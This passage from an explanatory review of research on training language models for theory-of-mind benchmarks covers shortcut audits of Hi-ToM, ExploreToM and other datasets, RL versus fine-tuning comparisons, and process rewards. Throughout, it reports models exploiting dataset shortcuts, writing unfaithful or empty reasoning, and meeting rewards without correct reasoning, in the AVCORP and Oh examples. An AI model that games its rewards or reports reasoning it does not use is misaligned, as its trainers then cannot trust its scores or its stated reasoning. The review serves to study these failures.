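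The scores are consistent with a test of 120 questions per order, so differences of a few points mean little. But training on fourth-order questions alone cut first-order accuracy from 65.8% to 35.0% (fifth row), which is far too large a fall to be chance. To work out what Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks, a reasoner must be able to work out what one person thinks. A model that had learned to answer fourth-order questions by tracking beliefs should therefore not have become worse at first-order ones.

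Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model exploited regularities in Hi-ToM's templates that are stronger in higher-order questions. This agrees with the simple rule that Zhong and colleagues later found. He and colleagues report that the correct fourth-order answer matches the first-order answer in only 22.2% of cases. First-order accuracy may therefore have suffered because a habit that suits fourth-order questions will often produce the wrong container for first-order ones.

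There are more innocent explanations for part of the curve. Few of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on four different events, as You and colleagues showed, so even a careful reasoner might find many of them no harder than first-order ones. First-order questions may also be harder than they look, because half of the stories contain false claims and the answer can depend on whether a character believes them. GPT-4's score fell by 32 points on first-order questions and 11 points on fourth-order ones when He and colleagues increased the number of lies per story from zero to four. However, their scoring counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions correctly, which left the fourth-order score less room to fall.

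An inverted curve can appear without this kind of training. *XToM* (2025), which tests models in several languages, found that most models did better on second-order than on first-order false-belief questions in its version of FANToM. The inversion alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is exploiting a pattern. The collapse after fourth-order training is stronger evidence, because the first-order questions were no harder after training than before.

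### Why Lu and colleagues saw more transfer

Lu and colleagues' gains extended to every test, but most of those tests closely resembled the training data. The fourth-order questions came from the same script as the training data, and Lu and colleagues' best model did about as well on them as Sarangi and Salam's. The retold ExploreToM stories differed from the originals only in style.

ToMi is a separate dataset, but He and colleagues modeled Hi-ToM's questions and distracting sentences on ToMi's, and the stories share their phrasing. One ToMi story has the sentence "Amelia moved the jeans to the treasure_chest", and in the Hi-ToM story about the workshop, Emma moves the pear to the "blue_suitcase" in a sentence of the same form, so a model that has learned to read one dataset has largely learned to read the other. The gains disappeared on OpenToM, which differs in its prose, its questions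 and the steps needed to answer them.

### Later experiments

Sarangi and Salam trained a single model size, once per mixture. Experiments from 2026 support parts of their result and qualify others. Zhong and colleagues trained 3B and 7B models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. With reinforcement learning and written reasoning, the 7B model fell from 43.6% to 35.3%, close to the fall from 44.4% to 37.1% in Sarangi and Salam's experiment, and the 3B model fell from 38.5% to 31.3%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by similar amounts. When they trained on Hi-ToM, accuracy was again higher on third- and fourth-order questions (over 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%). However, training on a dataset they had screened for shortcuts did improve scores on other datasets.

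The size of the gains on familiar material varies as well. With the same 7B model, GRPO and free-form reasoning, Oh and colleagues reached 46.1% on Hi-ToM, compared with Sarangi and Salam's 82.9%. Oh and colleagues made two passes through 720 questions instead of ten through 900 and capped each output at 512 tokens, but they did not isolate the cause of the difference. For each dataset, they tested only on new questions from that same dataset, so their results can't show whether a skill carries over from one dataset to another.

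The best evidence against a general failure comes from Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*. They trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 700 expert-written questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal language, designed so that surface clues would not give away the answer. In one version of the experiment, they rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, much as Sarangi and Salam had. The 8B model improved on all six datasets it had not trained on. Its score rose from 55.0% to 62.3% on Hi-ToM and from 61.8% to 94.3% on SimpleToM, which tests whether a model can use what a character knows to predict what the character will do.

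The 4B model gained 36 points on SimpleToM but lost about 3 on Hi-ToM and 3 on TactfulToM, a test about white lies. Some of the 8B model's gains depend on a weak starting point. On MotiveBench, a test about people's motives, it rose from 68.8% to 88.9%, but the untrained model scored 79.3% with its thinking mode switched off.

Wu and colleagues changed both the training questions and the starting model, so their experiment can't show which change made transfer possible. Newer models might be more robust. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that training with verifiable rewards makes models more robust on such tasks without giving them new ways to reason. However, it compares existing reasoning models with their base versions and does not train any on belief questions. Wu and colleagues' tests were all multiple choice, like their training questions, so they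 did not test the change of format on which the models trained on FANToM failed.

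## Shortcuts in the training data and what happens when they are removed

Zhong and colleagues also saw fourth-order scores rise above first-order ones while comparing training methods on Hi-ToM and FANToM. They suspected the data, so they checked eight datasets for shortcuts and found them in four, including every dataset that Lu and colleagues and Sarangi and Salam had trained on. On the other four, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning, and the trained model also did better on several tests meant to distinguish belief tracking from shortcuts. But most of its gains on one dataset still didn't transfer to another.

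### The audit

The audit has two parts. In the first, a language model reads a small sample of stories, questions and answers and proposes rules that might predict the answers without any reasoning about minds, such as "choose the container mentioned last". Zhong and colleagues turned each rule into a short program and ran it on questions outside the sample. A rule with accuracy A counts as a shortcut if

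A − A₀ ≥ 0.20

where A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference also has to be statistically significant. They ran the whole search three times.

The strictness of this test depends on the number of answer options. With two equally common answers, a rule must be right 70% of the time for a dataset to fail. With Hi-ToM's 15 options, about 27% could be enough, so a dataset could fail because of a rule that is usually wrong. The accuracy of the rules is therefore more informative than whether the dataset passes.

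The second part looks for clues in the wording, such as the length of an option or how many words it shares with the story. For each feature Z, Zhong and colleagues computed its mutual information with Y, which records whether an option is correct:

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))]

This measures how much knowing the feature reduces the uncertainty about the answer. Dividing it by the total uncertainty (the entropy of Y) gives a score between 0 and 1. A dataset fails if its average score over all features is at least 0.15.

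Suppose every question has two options. If the longer one is right 80% of the time, length scores 0.28. If it is right 70% of the time, length scores 0.12 and the dataset passes. Averaging across features can also hide a strong clue. If length scores 0.28 and one other feature scores 0, the average is 0.14.

ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed, and the shortcut rules scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o on them. The four that passed were OpenToM, ToMATO (conversations between characters whose thoughts are hidden from each other), and MMToM and MuMA-ToM, which combine text with video. Questions that only require tracking objects and people were especially prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions were much less so. Passing is weaker evidence than failing because undiscovered shortcuts may remain, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

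### A Hi-ToM story worked through

Hi-ToM did worst. Zhong and colleagues report that a single rule answers 95% of its questions correctly, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The rule is to answer with the object's location at the moment the person named first in the question leaves.

A story in Lu and colleagues' appendix shows how such a rule compares with actual reasoning. The story has three visits to a playroom, and everyone gathers in a waiting room after each one.

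| Visit | Who enters | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Olivia, Chloe, Oliver, Lily, Avery | The tangerine is in a blue crate. Olivia moves it to a blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves, then Oliver. Lily moves it to a red bottle and leaves. Avery moves it back to the blue crate and leaves. |
| 2 | Olivia, Lily, Oliver | Olivia moves it from the blue crate to the blue pantry and leaves. Lily leaves, then Oliver. |
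| 3 | Olivia, Oliver, Lily, Avery | The tangerine is in the blue pantry. Olivia leaves. Oliver moves it to a red drawer and leaves. Lily moves it to a green suitcase and leaves. Avery is the last one there. |

Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?

Chloe was in the playroom only once. When she left, the tangerine was in the blue pantry, and Lily and Avery had both seen Olivia put it there. Nobody mentioned the tangerine in the waiting room, so Chloe has no reason to change her mind. She thinks Lily knows that Avery thinks it is in the pantry. Oliver was still in the playroom when Chloe left, so he knows what she had seen. He later moved the tangerine himself, but he knows Chloe wasn't there, so the answer is the blue pantry.

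This derivation uses one convention of the dataset, that people assume things stay where they last saw them.

Oliver is the outermost person, and he leaves the playroom three times. The tangerine is in the blue pantry the first two times and in the red drawer the third time. The rule is therefore right if it refers to his first exit and wrong if it refers to his last. The paper's appendix gives the rule as "always predict the object's location when the outer-most agent leaves" but doesn't specify which exit. Shao-Yuan Lo, a co-author, adds "regardless of what happens afterward" in the lecture slides *擺脫學習偷吃步* (2026), which suggests the first exit.

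Even on that reading, the rule works here only because nobody moved the tangerine after Chloe left and before Oliver did. It fails on the story about Ella's tomato, where Gracie is the outermost person. She leaves only once, just after moving the tomato to the red bucket, but the answer is the red envelope.

One failure is compatible with 99% accuracy, but there should be many more failures. According to He and colleagues, the Hi-ToM script picks the people in a question at random. If their order is also random, the outermost of four people is the first to leave only a quarter of the time. The false claims in some stories can also change beliefs after everyone has left the room. The program Zhong and colleagues ran may have differed from their description.

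The shortcut from the workshop story, which bases the answer on whichever person named in the question left first, gives the right answer for both stories if only each person's last exit counts. Chloe's exit determines the answer in the tangerine story, and Ella's determines it in the tomato story.

This rule follows if everyone enters together, people leave one at a time, and nobody talks afterward. Consider where A thinks B thinks the object is. If B left first, A saw where the object was when B left. If A left first, A assumes that nothing has changed since. Either way, the answer is the object's location when the first of the two left. The same argument applies with a third or fourth person, so the order of the names doesn't matter.

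The rule is a valid summary of belief tracking for such stories, but it can fail when someone hears a rumor or comes back while others are away.

A rule that fits the data is not necessarily the rule a model learns. Zhong and colleagues print part of a trace from a model trained on Hi-ToM, for a question about beans and a chain of people ending with Jack. The model worked out where Jack had last seen the beans and gave that as the answer for the whole chain. It ignored everyone else's perspective, but it wasn't following the rule about the outermost person either, because Jack is the innermost.

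### Shortcuts in the other three datasets

In ExploreToM, many questions ask which room someone will search, and many stories have only one room. The rule of naming that room applies to 58% of questions and is correct on 98% of them. For the other 42%, naming the most recently mentioned container is correct 72% of the time. Together, the two rules are correct on 87% of all questions, and adding a third rule for questions about where something was at the beginning raises this to 91%.

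A second-order question can require little reasoning, as one of Lu and colleagues' examples shows. Abigail moves a flashlight from a toolbox to a backpack in a backstage tent, and Kayla and Amelia come in later. The question is in which room Abigail thinks Kayla will search for the backpack, but the tent is the only room in the story. The trained 7B-1M model answered correctly even though it had written both that Abigail leaves the tent and that she doesn't.

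The rules for ToMi are weaker evidence of a shortcut. One rule answers with the last container whenever a question contains "really" or "now", and the other answers with the first container whenever it contains "beginning". Together they reach 75%. But these questions are about where an object is or was, so the rules are the correct way to answer them. The result shows that a high overall score on ToMi can hide poor performance on beliefs, but it doesn't show that the belief questions have a shortcut.

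A model can guess some FANToM answers from the wording. For questions about whether someone knows something, "yes" is right 85% of the time when that person's name appears in the relevant part of the conversation. In two-option factual questions, an option containing "does not provide" is always wrong. Neither rule covers the two-option questions about false beliefs that Sarangi and Salam used, so the audit doesn't explain why their model improved so much on those.

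### Training on datasets that failed and passed

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model Sarangi and Salam had used, in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the answers, GRPO with written reasoning, and GRPO with an instruction to give only the answer. The third separates the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results of training on ExploreToM, which failed the audit, and on OpenToM, which passed.

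| Training method | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained on OpenToM, tested on OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

On ExploreToM, all three methods scored above 94%, and reasoning did not help. All three also lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM. On OpenToM, the methods differed by up to 10 points, and reinforcement learning with reasoning scored highest.

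The effect of model size followed the same pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, a 3B model did as well as the 7B model on ExploreToM (96.4% for the 3B model, 95.8% for the 7B) but worse on OpenToM (77.4% and 83.1%). If small models match larger ones on a test after training, a simple rule may be enough to solve it. This may also be true of the fourth-order questions on which Lu and colleagues' 0.5B model beat their 7B model.

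On OpenToM, the advantage of reinforcement learning with reasoning over supervised fine-tuning came from second-order questions about objects, where it led 87.7% to 77.3%, and questions about attitude, where it led 76% to 65%. Attitude questions ask whether a character would feel positive, neutral or negative about what someone did. Both methods averaged 95.0% on first-order questions about objects.

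Reinforcement learning without reasoning got 36% of the attitude questions right, the same as before training. On the other questions, it averaged 85.8%, close to the 86.2% for supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning with reasoning averaged 91.3%. So reasoning helped throughout, but the low overall score of reinforcement learning without it comes from the attitude questions. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical answers, and a model that replies with a single word may give the same word every time. That could explain why accuracy on the attitude questions didn't improve, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test this.

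Reasoning also helped on the other datasets that passed. On ToMATO, reinforcement learning with reasoning scored 90.0%, compared with 87.9% for supervised fine-tuning and 87.1% for reinforcement learning without reasoning. With a version of the model that accepts images, reinforcement learning with reasoning averaged 82.20% on the two video datasets, 7.45 points more than supervised fine-tuning.

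Zhong and colleagues did not use supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, because good reasoning traces cost much more to collect than answers. Their comparison therefore leaves open whether practice in writing out the reasoning could have brought the same gains without reinforcement learning.

The studies also differ in learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model. Zhong and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, whereas Lu and colleagues used a rate 20 times lower for reinforcement learning. The best rate differs between methods, so neither choice was necessarily unfair, but such settings may explain part of the disagreement about which method is better.

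It is also uncertain how much of the contrast between ExploreToM and OpenToM is due to shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues call shortcuts the root cause, but they switched datasets instead of removing the shortcuts from one, and the two datasets also differ in their prose and questions. Hi-ToM, where scores fell after training on ExploreToM, had itself failed the audit.

### Tests that separate belief tracking from shortcuts

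A high score on OpenToM could still come from a shortcut that the audit missed, so Zhong and colleagues tested the trained models on questions where a shortcut should be less useful. All the trained models in this table learned from OpenToM, and those in the first row learned only from its first-order questions.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
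|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order questions | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Stories moved to new settings | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Stories rewritten to change the answer | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

A model that had learned only to report one person's belief would fail whenever the answer to a second-order question differed from that belief. After training with reinforcement learning, accuracy was 95.0% on first-order questions and 74.3% on second-order ones. This drop would be expected if a second mind makes the problem harder, but the pattern on Hi-ToM was the opposite. Reinforcement learning had its largest lead over supervised fine-tuning on questions about an object's exact location (59% to 44%).

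But supervised fine-tuning, without any written reasoning, also scored almost 20 points higher than the untrained model. Some of the improvement probably came from familiarity with the stories and the answer format. The test also stops at second order, because Zhong and colleagues found no higher-order dataset without heavy shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 move OpenToM's stories from homes to hospitals, museums and airports without changing their logic. The change lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 7.2 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning model evidently didn't depend on household vocabulary. However, it could still be using a shortcut based on the order of events, which would work as well in the new settings as tracking beliefs.

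Changing a story's logic is a more direct test. Tomer Ullman did this in 2023, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person held the false belief.

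Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 make small changes of this kind to OpenToM stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", so that the correct answer changed. A model relying on some other part of the story would keep giving the old answer. The changes lowered accuracy by 17.1 points for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning (from 83.1% to 66.0%) and by 7.9 points for the one trained with reinforcement learning (from 89.1% to 81.2%). On ToMATO, the drops were 14.1 and 4.7 points.

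They also estimated how often a model that was right about the original story was right about the rewritten one as well. The lowest possible value is

(accuracy on originals + accuracy on rewrites − 1) / accuracy on originals

With reinforcement learning, the model must have answered correctly on the rewrites of at least (0.891 + 0.812 − 1)/0.891, or about 79%, of the stories it got right in their original form. The share could be as high as 0.812/0.891, or 91%, if every correct answer to a rewrite belongs to a story the model also got right originally. The range for supervised fine-tuning is 59% to 79%. The two ranges barely touch, so the advantage of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on which stories each model got right.

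This is the best evidence in the study that the model used relevant information, but it doesn't prove that the model tracked beliefs. A model that associates "dislike" with a negative attitude would pass some of these tests without tracking what anyone knows. Some rewrites were also ambiguous, and Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the errors that remained after reinforcement learning to this ambiguity.

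Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised accuracy on two other datasets, by 9 points on ExploreToM and 2.9 on ToMATO. The ExploreToM gain is less convincing because that dataset failed the audit. A model would improve on it merely by getting better at naming the only room in a story. ToMATO passed the audit, but its gain is small compared with the 43 points gained on OpenToM.

Supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered accuracy on ToMATO by 10.7 points. Reinforcement learning at least did not harm this related skill, much as it preserved arithmetic ability in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

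**Reasoning traces.** Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to grade traces from 0 to 10 for logical consistency and for faithfulness to the story. The grades rose or fell depending on the training data:

| Training and test data | Logical consistency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 4.2 → 8.3 | 2.2 → 9.4 |
| ExploreToM | 4.5 → 1.0 | 3.2 → 9.8 |

After training on ExploreToM, the model produced traces with few false statements about the story but almost no reasoning. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model using a shortcut can answer in a few words without inventing facts. This resembles the reasoning collapse that Lu and colleagues saw, but here it happened in a 7B model.

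When the untrained model received the OpenToM traces with the final answer removed, its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The answer may still have appeared earlier in the trace, as in Lu and colleagues' version of this test. Three doctoral students examined the trained model's mistakes and found that about half came from losing track of the person or object in question, for example by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. In about 15%, the reasoning was correct but the model chose the wrong option.

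As a language model writes each word, it assigns attention weights that control how much information it takes from each earlier word. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and Grant moves a banana out of his reach. When the model trained with reasoning inferred Matthew's attitude, its attention centered on the two sentences with those facts. The untrained model's attention was more scattered.

For a broader check, the three students marked the sentences needed to answer each of 100 questions. In 89% of cases, the three sentences that received the most attention from the trained model included all the marked sentences. For the few questions with more than three marked sentences, it was enough that all three were marked. Zhong and colleagues don't report this figure for the untrained model or for supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the overlap is due to training.

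Attention maps are weak evidence. These maps covered only the model's last layer, and a sentence can receive attention without affecting the answer. At best, a map shows which sentences the model used, not whether it combined them by reasoning about someone's belief.

Experiments that change a model's internal states can provide stronger evidence. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), researchers took a model that was about to answer "coffee" and replaced some of its internal states with states from another story, where the answer was "tea". Replacing states in late layers changed the answer to "tea", while replacing them in somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", which was not the answer to either story. The researchers had predicted this because they believed those earlier layers hold a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself.

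*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment on two 7B models that had not been trained specifically on belief questions. Researchers could separately identify a character's belief and the true state of the world from the models' internal activity, and altering the corresponding activity changed the models' answers. A model that writes no reasoning may therefore still represent beliefs internally, and only experiments of this kind could show whether reinforcement learning strengthens those representations.

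### How far the audit reconciles the 2025 studies

The audit largely explains why supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Both of their training datasets failed the audit, as did ToMi, their additional test. Zhong and colleagues got the same result on ExploreToM and a different one on OpenToM. According to Lo's slides, Lu and colleagues' findings "may not be true", but this applies only to the general claim that supervised fine-tuning is as good as reinforcement learning. The audit confirms their narrower claim that a model can do well on these benchmarks without explicit reasoning. Lu and colleagues had themselves suspected patterns in the data.

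The audit may also explain the failure that Sarangi and Salam reported. They trained on three datasets with shortcuts and tested on OpenToM, which has no known ones, so a model that had learned only shortcuts would have gained nothing there. But shortcuts may not be the whole explanation. If they were, training on one dataset without known shortcuts should have produced large gains on others. In the only such test in Zhong and colleagues' study, training on OpenToM raised the score on ToMATO by 2.9 points. That is close to the 2.6 points that the best of Sarangi and Salam's seven models gained on OpenToM, which they didn't consider a significant improvement.

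In a later version of their paper, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, Sarangi and Salam (2026) also advise caution about small gains. They report that improvements on unfamiliar tests appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other unfamiliar tests. Zhong and colleagues averaged three training runs, which makes a lucky result less likely, but they tested transfer only from one clean dataset to another.

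In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues oppose any training on evaluation benchmarks, arguing that it leads to narrow overfitting. Results from OpenToM, which is also an evaluation benchmark, suggest that this objection goes too far, since training on it improved performance on higher-order questions, rewritten stories and new settings. But all of those tests used OpenToM's own kinds of stories and questions. A dataset can be free of known shortcuts and still cover too little of social life to teach a general skill. The broader gains in *Social-R1* came from training on questions about desires, emotions and intentions as well as beliefs, though that experiment also used newer models.

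## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhong and colleagues rewarded only the answer and the layout, so how well their model reasoned depended on whether the training questions required reasoning. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to make the model write its reasoning in a set form that includes a step it tends to skip. The other is to score the content of the reasoning.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

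One such step leads from a belief to the action that follows from it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and whether paying would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

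| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would have scored higher than 15.3%, so GPT-4o apparently judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o still reached only 42.2% on judgment. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally helped less. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o reasoned at length that her neighbor would keep away and call animal control.

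In every story in the test, the main character is unaware, so the right judgment is always "reasonable". A model that always assumed the character was unaware would get full marks on all three questions, which becomes a problem once models are trained.

A model can also choose the correct action when the beliefs it writes down are wrong. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) compared models' choices at 218 decision points with the tables of beliefs they wrote separately. A 9B model chose correctly at 158 points, but its table had at least one error at 157 of them. At 26 points, a Gemini model chose wrongly even though its whole table was right.

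### One rule before the answer

Oh and colleagues suspect that models can make individual inferences but fail to connect them. In October 2026 they reported training models to write a single if-then rule before answering. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

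The reward was 2 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 for a valid layout or −0.5 for an invalid one. A layout was valid if it had an answer and a rule, and the rule contained the word "if" followed by some text. Oh and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 14B, on Hi-ToM, ToMi, OpenToM and BigToM, the dataset behind Noor's story. The averages over all models and datasets were:

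| Method | Answer only | Free-form reasoning | Rule, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 45.5% | – | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.7% | – | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | – | 67.0% | 74.2% |

The rules took 25 tokens on average and the free-form traces 52. Three Llama models showed much the same advantage for rules under GRPO.

Supervised fine-tuning to imitate rules lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with training on answers alone. Oh and colleagues suggest that the models prioritized producing a rule over answering correctly. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning counts every word of the target, and a rule has many more words than an answer.

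Some of the rules may also have been bad examples. GPT-5-mini wrote them without seeing the answers, and Oh and colleagues counted a rule as valid if GPT-5-mini then answered correctly with its help. In one example, Jackson leaves a cellar while the corn is in a chest, and Charlotte then moves it to a crate while Benjamin watches. Jackson should think that Benjamin thinks the corn is still in the chest. But under the reference rule, Jackson will think that Benjamin thinks it is in the crate, where Benjamin saw Charlotte put it. If this rule passed the check, GPT-5-mini must have answered correctly without following it.

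### How much of the gain comes from the rule

Before reinforcement learning, the rule-writing models had a short warm-up, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on at most 80 of GPT-5-mini's rules per dataset. The free-form models had none. Without the warm-up, the advantage of rules over free-form reasoning shrank to 0.84 points, and the warm-up added another 5.95. On Hi-ToM, Oh and colleagues also tried limiting free-form reasoning to about one sentence. Averaging their results for the five models in a single run gives:

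| Training on Hi-ToM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 35.7% |
| Free-form reasoning, about one sentence | 37.4% |
| Rule, no warm-up | 38.5% |
| Rule, after warm-up | 47.2% |

The if-then form by itself therefore adds about a point over a short trace of any kind. The warm-up may have helped by giving GRPO better rules to reinforce. A similar warm-up might have helped free-form reasoning just as much, but Oh and colleagues didn't try one.

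Unexpectedly, the gains averaged more than 11 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, whose questions are about the locations of objects, but only 4 points on BigToM, which Oh and colleagues chose partly because it tests the link between belief and action. Most of the BigToM gain came from the 0.5B model, and the 7B model gained 0.3 points. Oh and colleagues did not test any model on SimpleToM. Their results are stronger evidence that a rule helps a model keep track of beliefs than that it closes the gap between belief and action.

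Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether a rule is true or whether the model uses it. In one of their examples, the 0.5B model was asked where Noah will look for a sweater he last saw in a bucket, and it wrote, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." In another, the 14B model wrote that Benjamin had never entered the cellar, although he had watched the corn being moved there. Both models still answered correctly, so the training reward would have given both outputs the full 2.5 points.

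Oh and colleagues also tested the rules by giving them to GPT-4o-mini along with the stories. Rules from the 0.5B and 1.5B models lowered its accuracy. Rules from larger models raised it, except for those from the 3B model on Hi-ToM. The trained 1.5B model still scored 81.6% on ToMi itself, which suggests that its answers didn't depend on its rules. As with Lu and colleagues' traces, the larger models' rules may have helped by giving away the answer, since the prompt required a conclusion after "then". A more direct test would be to replace a model's rule with a false one and see whether its answer changes.

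### Checking the content with a program

A process reward is a reward for the steps of the reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible steps instead of valid ones may teach a model to sound right while becoming less reliable. A program can check the steps against an answer key instead of relying on a judge's impression, but it can check only what the key contains.

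Zhong and colleagues rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer because their models often confused whose mind a question was about. For each order of a question, the model had to name the person whose mental state was in question and the target of that state. A program gave 1 extra point only if every name was right. Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. Replacing GRPO with a variant called DAPO, without the extra reward, raised accuracy by similar amounts, to 90.8% and 91.1%. The names also appear in the question, so a model can earn the point by reading the question correctly and still reason badly about the story. Zhong and colleagues report no results for this reward on other datasets.

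*AVCORP* (2026) describes what can happen when a program checks only that the reasoning is complete. Its models had to write down hypotheses and suspicions about players in a game with hidden Good and Evil roles. Four of the five original rewards reached their ceiling during training, and two of the five could reach it even if the model failed to identify the Evil players. The researchers replaced those two with rewards that compare the model's guesses with the actual roles.

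### Scoring the content with language models

*Social-R1* has the most ambitious process reward. Wu and colleagues wanted to stop models from choosing an option first and inventing a justification afterward. Their reward draws on a psychological theory that divides social reasoning into four stages: noticing cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and choosing a response. GPT-4o scores whether a trace goes through the stages in order, and a reward model scores whether each stage is right. The total is

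R = R_format × R_length × [2 R_answer + τ (w_s R_structure + w_c R_content)]

where τ scales the process rewards and the weights w_s and w_c start at 1 and grow during training. The length reward favors traces of roughly 400 to 2,500 tokens without much repetition. Because the terms in the brackets add up, a trace can earn points for good reasoning even if its answer is wrong.

To train the reward model, Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct answer to each question and had it write reference reasoning. GPT-5 then scored sampled reasoning traces against these references. Traces with a right answer but poor reasoning were especially important as bad examples. The reward model agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs of traces. But without being given the answers, o3 gets only 59% of the questions in this dataset right, compared with 89% for people. Its references are justifications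 written to fit a known answer, which is what the reward was meant to discourage.

One of the paper's showcase examples suggests this is a real problem. Isabella loves rainforests, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites Ethan on a trip. According to the answer key, she most likely invites him to a museum tour, although the story doesn't mention Ethan's tastes. The trained 8B model gives the same answer, reasoning that the trip is probably a compromise between Isabella and her mother. In a similar question, a lawyer invites a painter out, and the right answer is an art gallery. A model could get the expected answer to both questions by habitually choosing the other person's taste over the inviter's.

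The process rewards did raise accuracy on datasets that played no part in training. These are averages over the six such datasets:

| Model | Untrained | Answer and format reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.4% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

For the 8B model, most of the improvement came from rewarding answers to varied questions. The further 2 points came largely from Hi-ToM, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 70.8%. Accuracy fell to 62.7% when Wu and colleagues removed only the length reward, and to 69.5% when they removed only the content reward. Preventing rambling therefore seems to have mattered more on Hi-ToM than checking the reasoning. The 4B model showed the opposite pattern, losing 7 points on Hi-ToM without the content reward and 2 without the length reward.

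The results on SimpleToM bear on Oh and colleagues' idea that models need an explicit rule to get from beliefs to actions:

| Model and reward | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 90.3% | 49.9% | 22.1% |
| 4B, answer and format | 92.7% | 85.4% | 90.9% |
| 4B, full | 86.5% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| 8B, untrained | 94.4% | 57.1% | 33.7% |
| 8B, answer and format | 97.9% | 86.5% | 98.6% |
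| 8B, full | 98.8% | 92.0% | 99.5% |

Rewarding correct answers closed most of the gap without prescribing how the model should reason. However, the fully trained 4B model judged every action correctly while making more mistakes than before about what people knew, so at least some of its judgments did not follow from a correct view of the person's knowledge. A general tendency to call actions reasonable would explain the perfect score.

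Wu and colleagues also had people check the stages of reasoning on 80 questions. With the content reward, 77.5% of the interpretations were correct, compared with 71.3% without it. The difference is five questions, so it is weak evidence that the reward improved the reasoning itself.

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compares the model's reasoning traces with references written by people. Its 7B model watches videos of simulated homes and must work out how to help. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back to look for it. The model describes what it sees, its own beliefs and Alice's, its desires and intentions, and the actions it will take. Another language model turns this text and the reference into lists of simple steps, and the reward measures how much the lists overlap.

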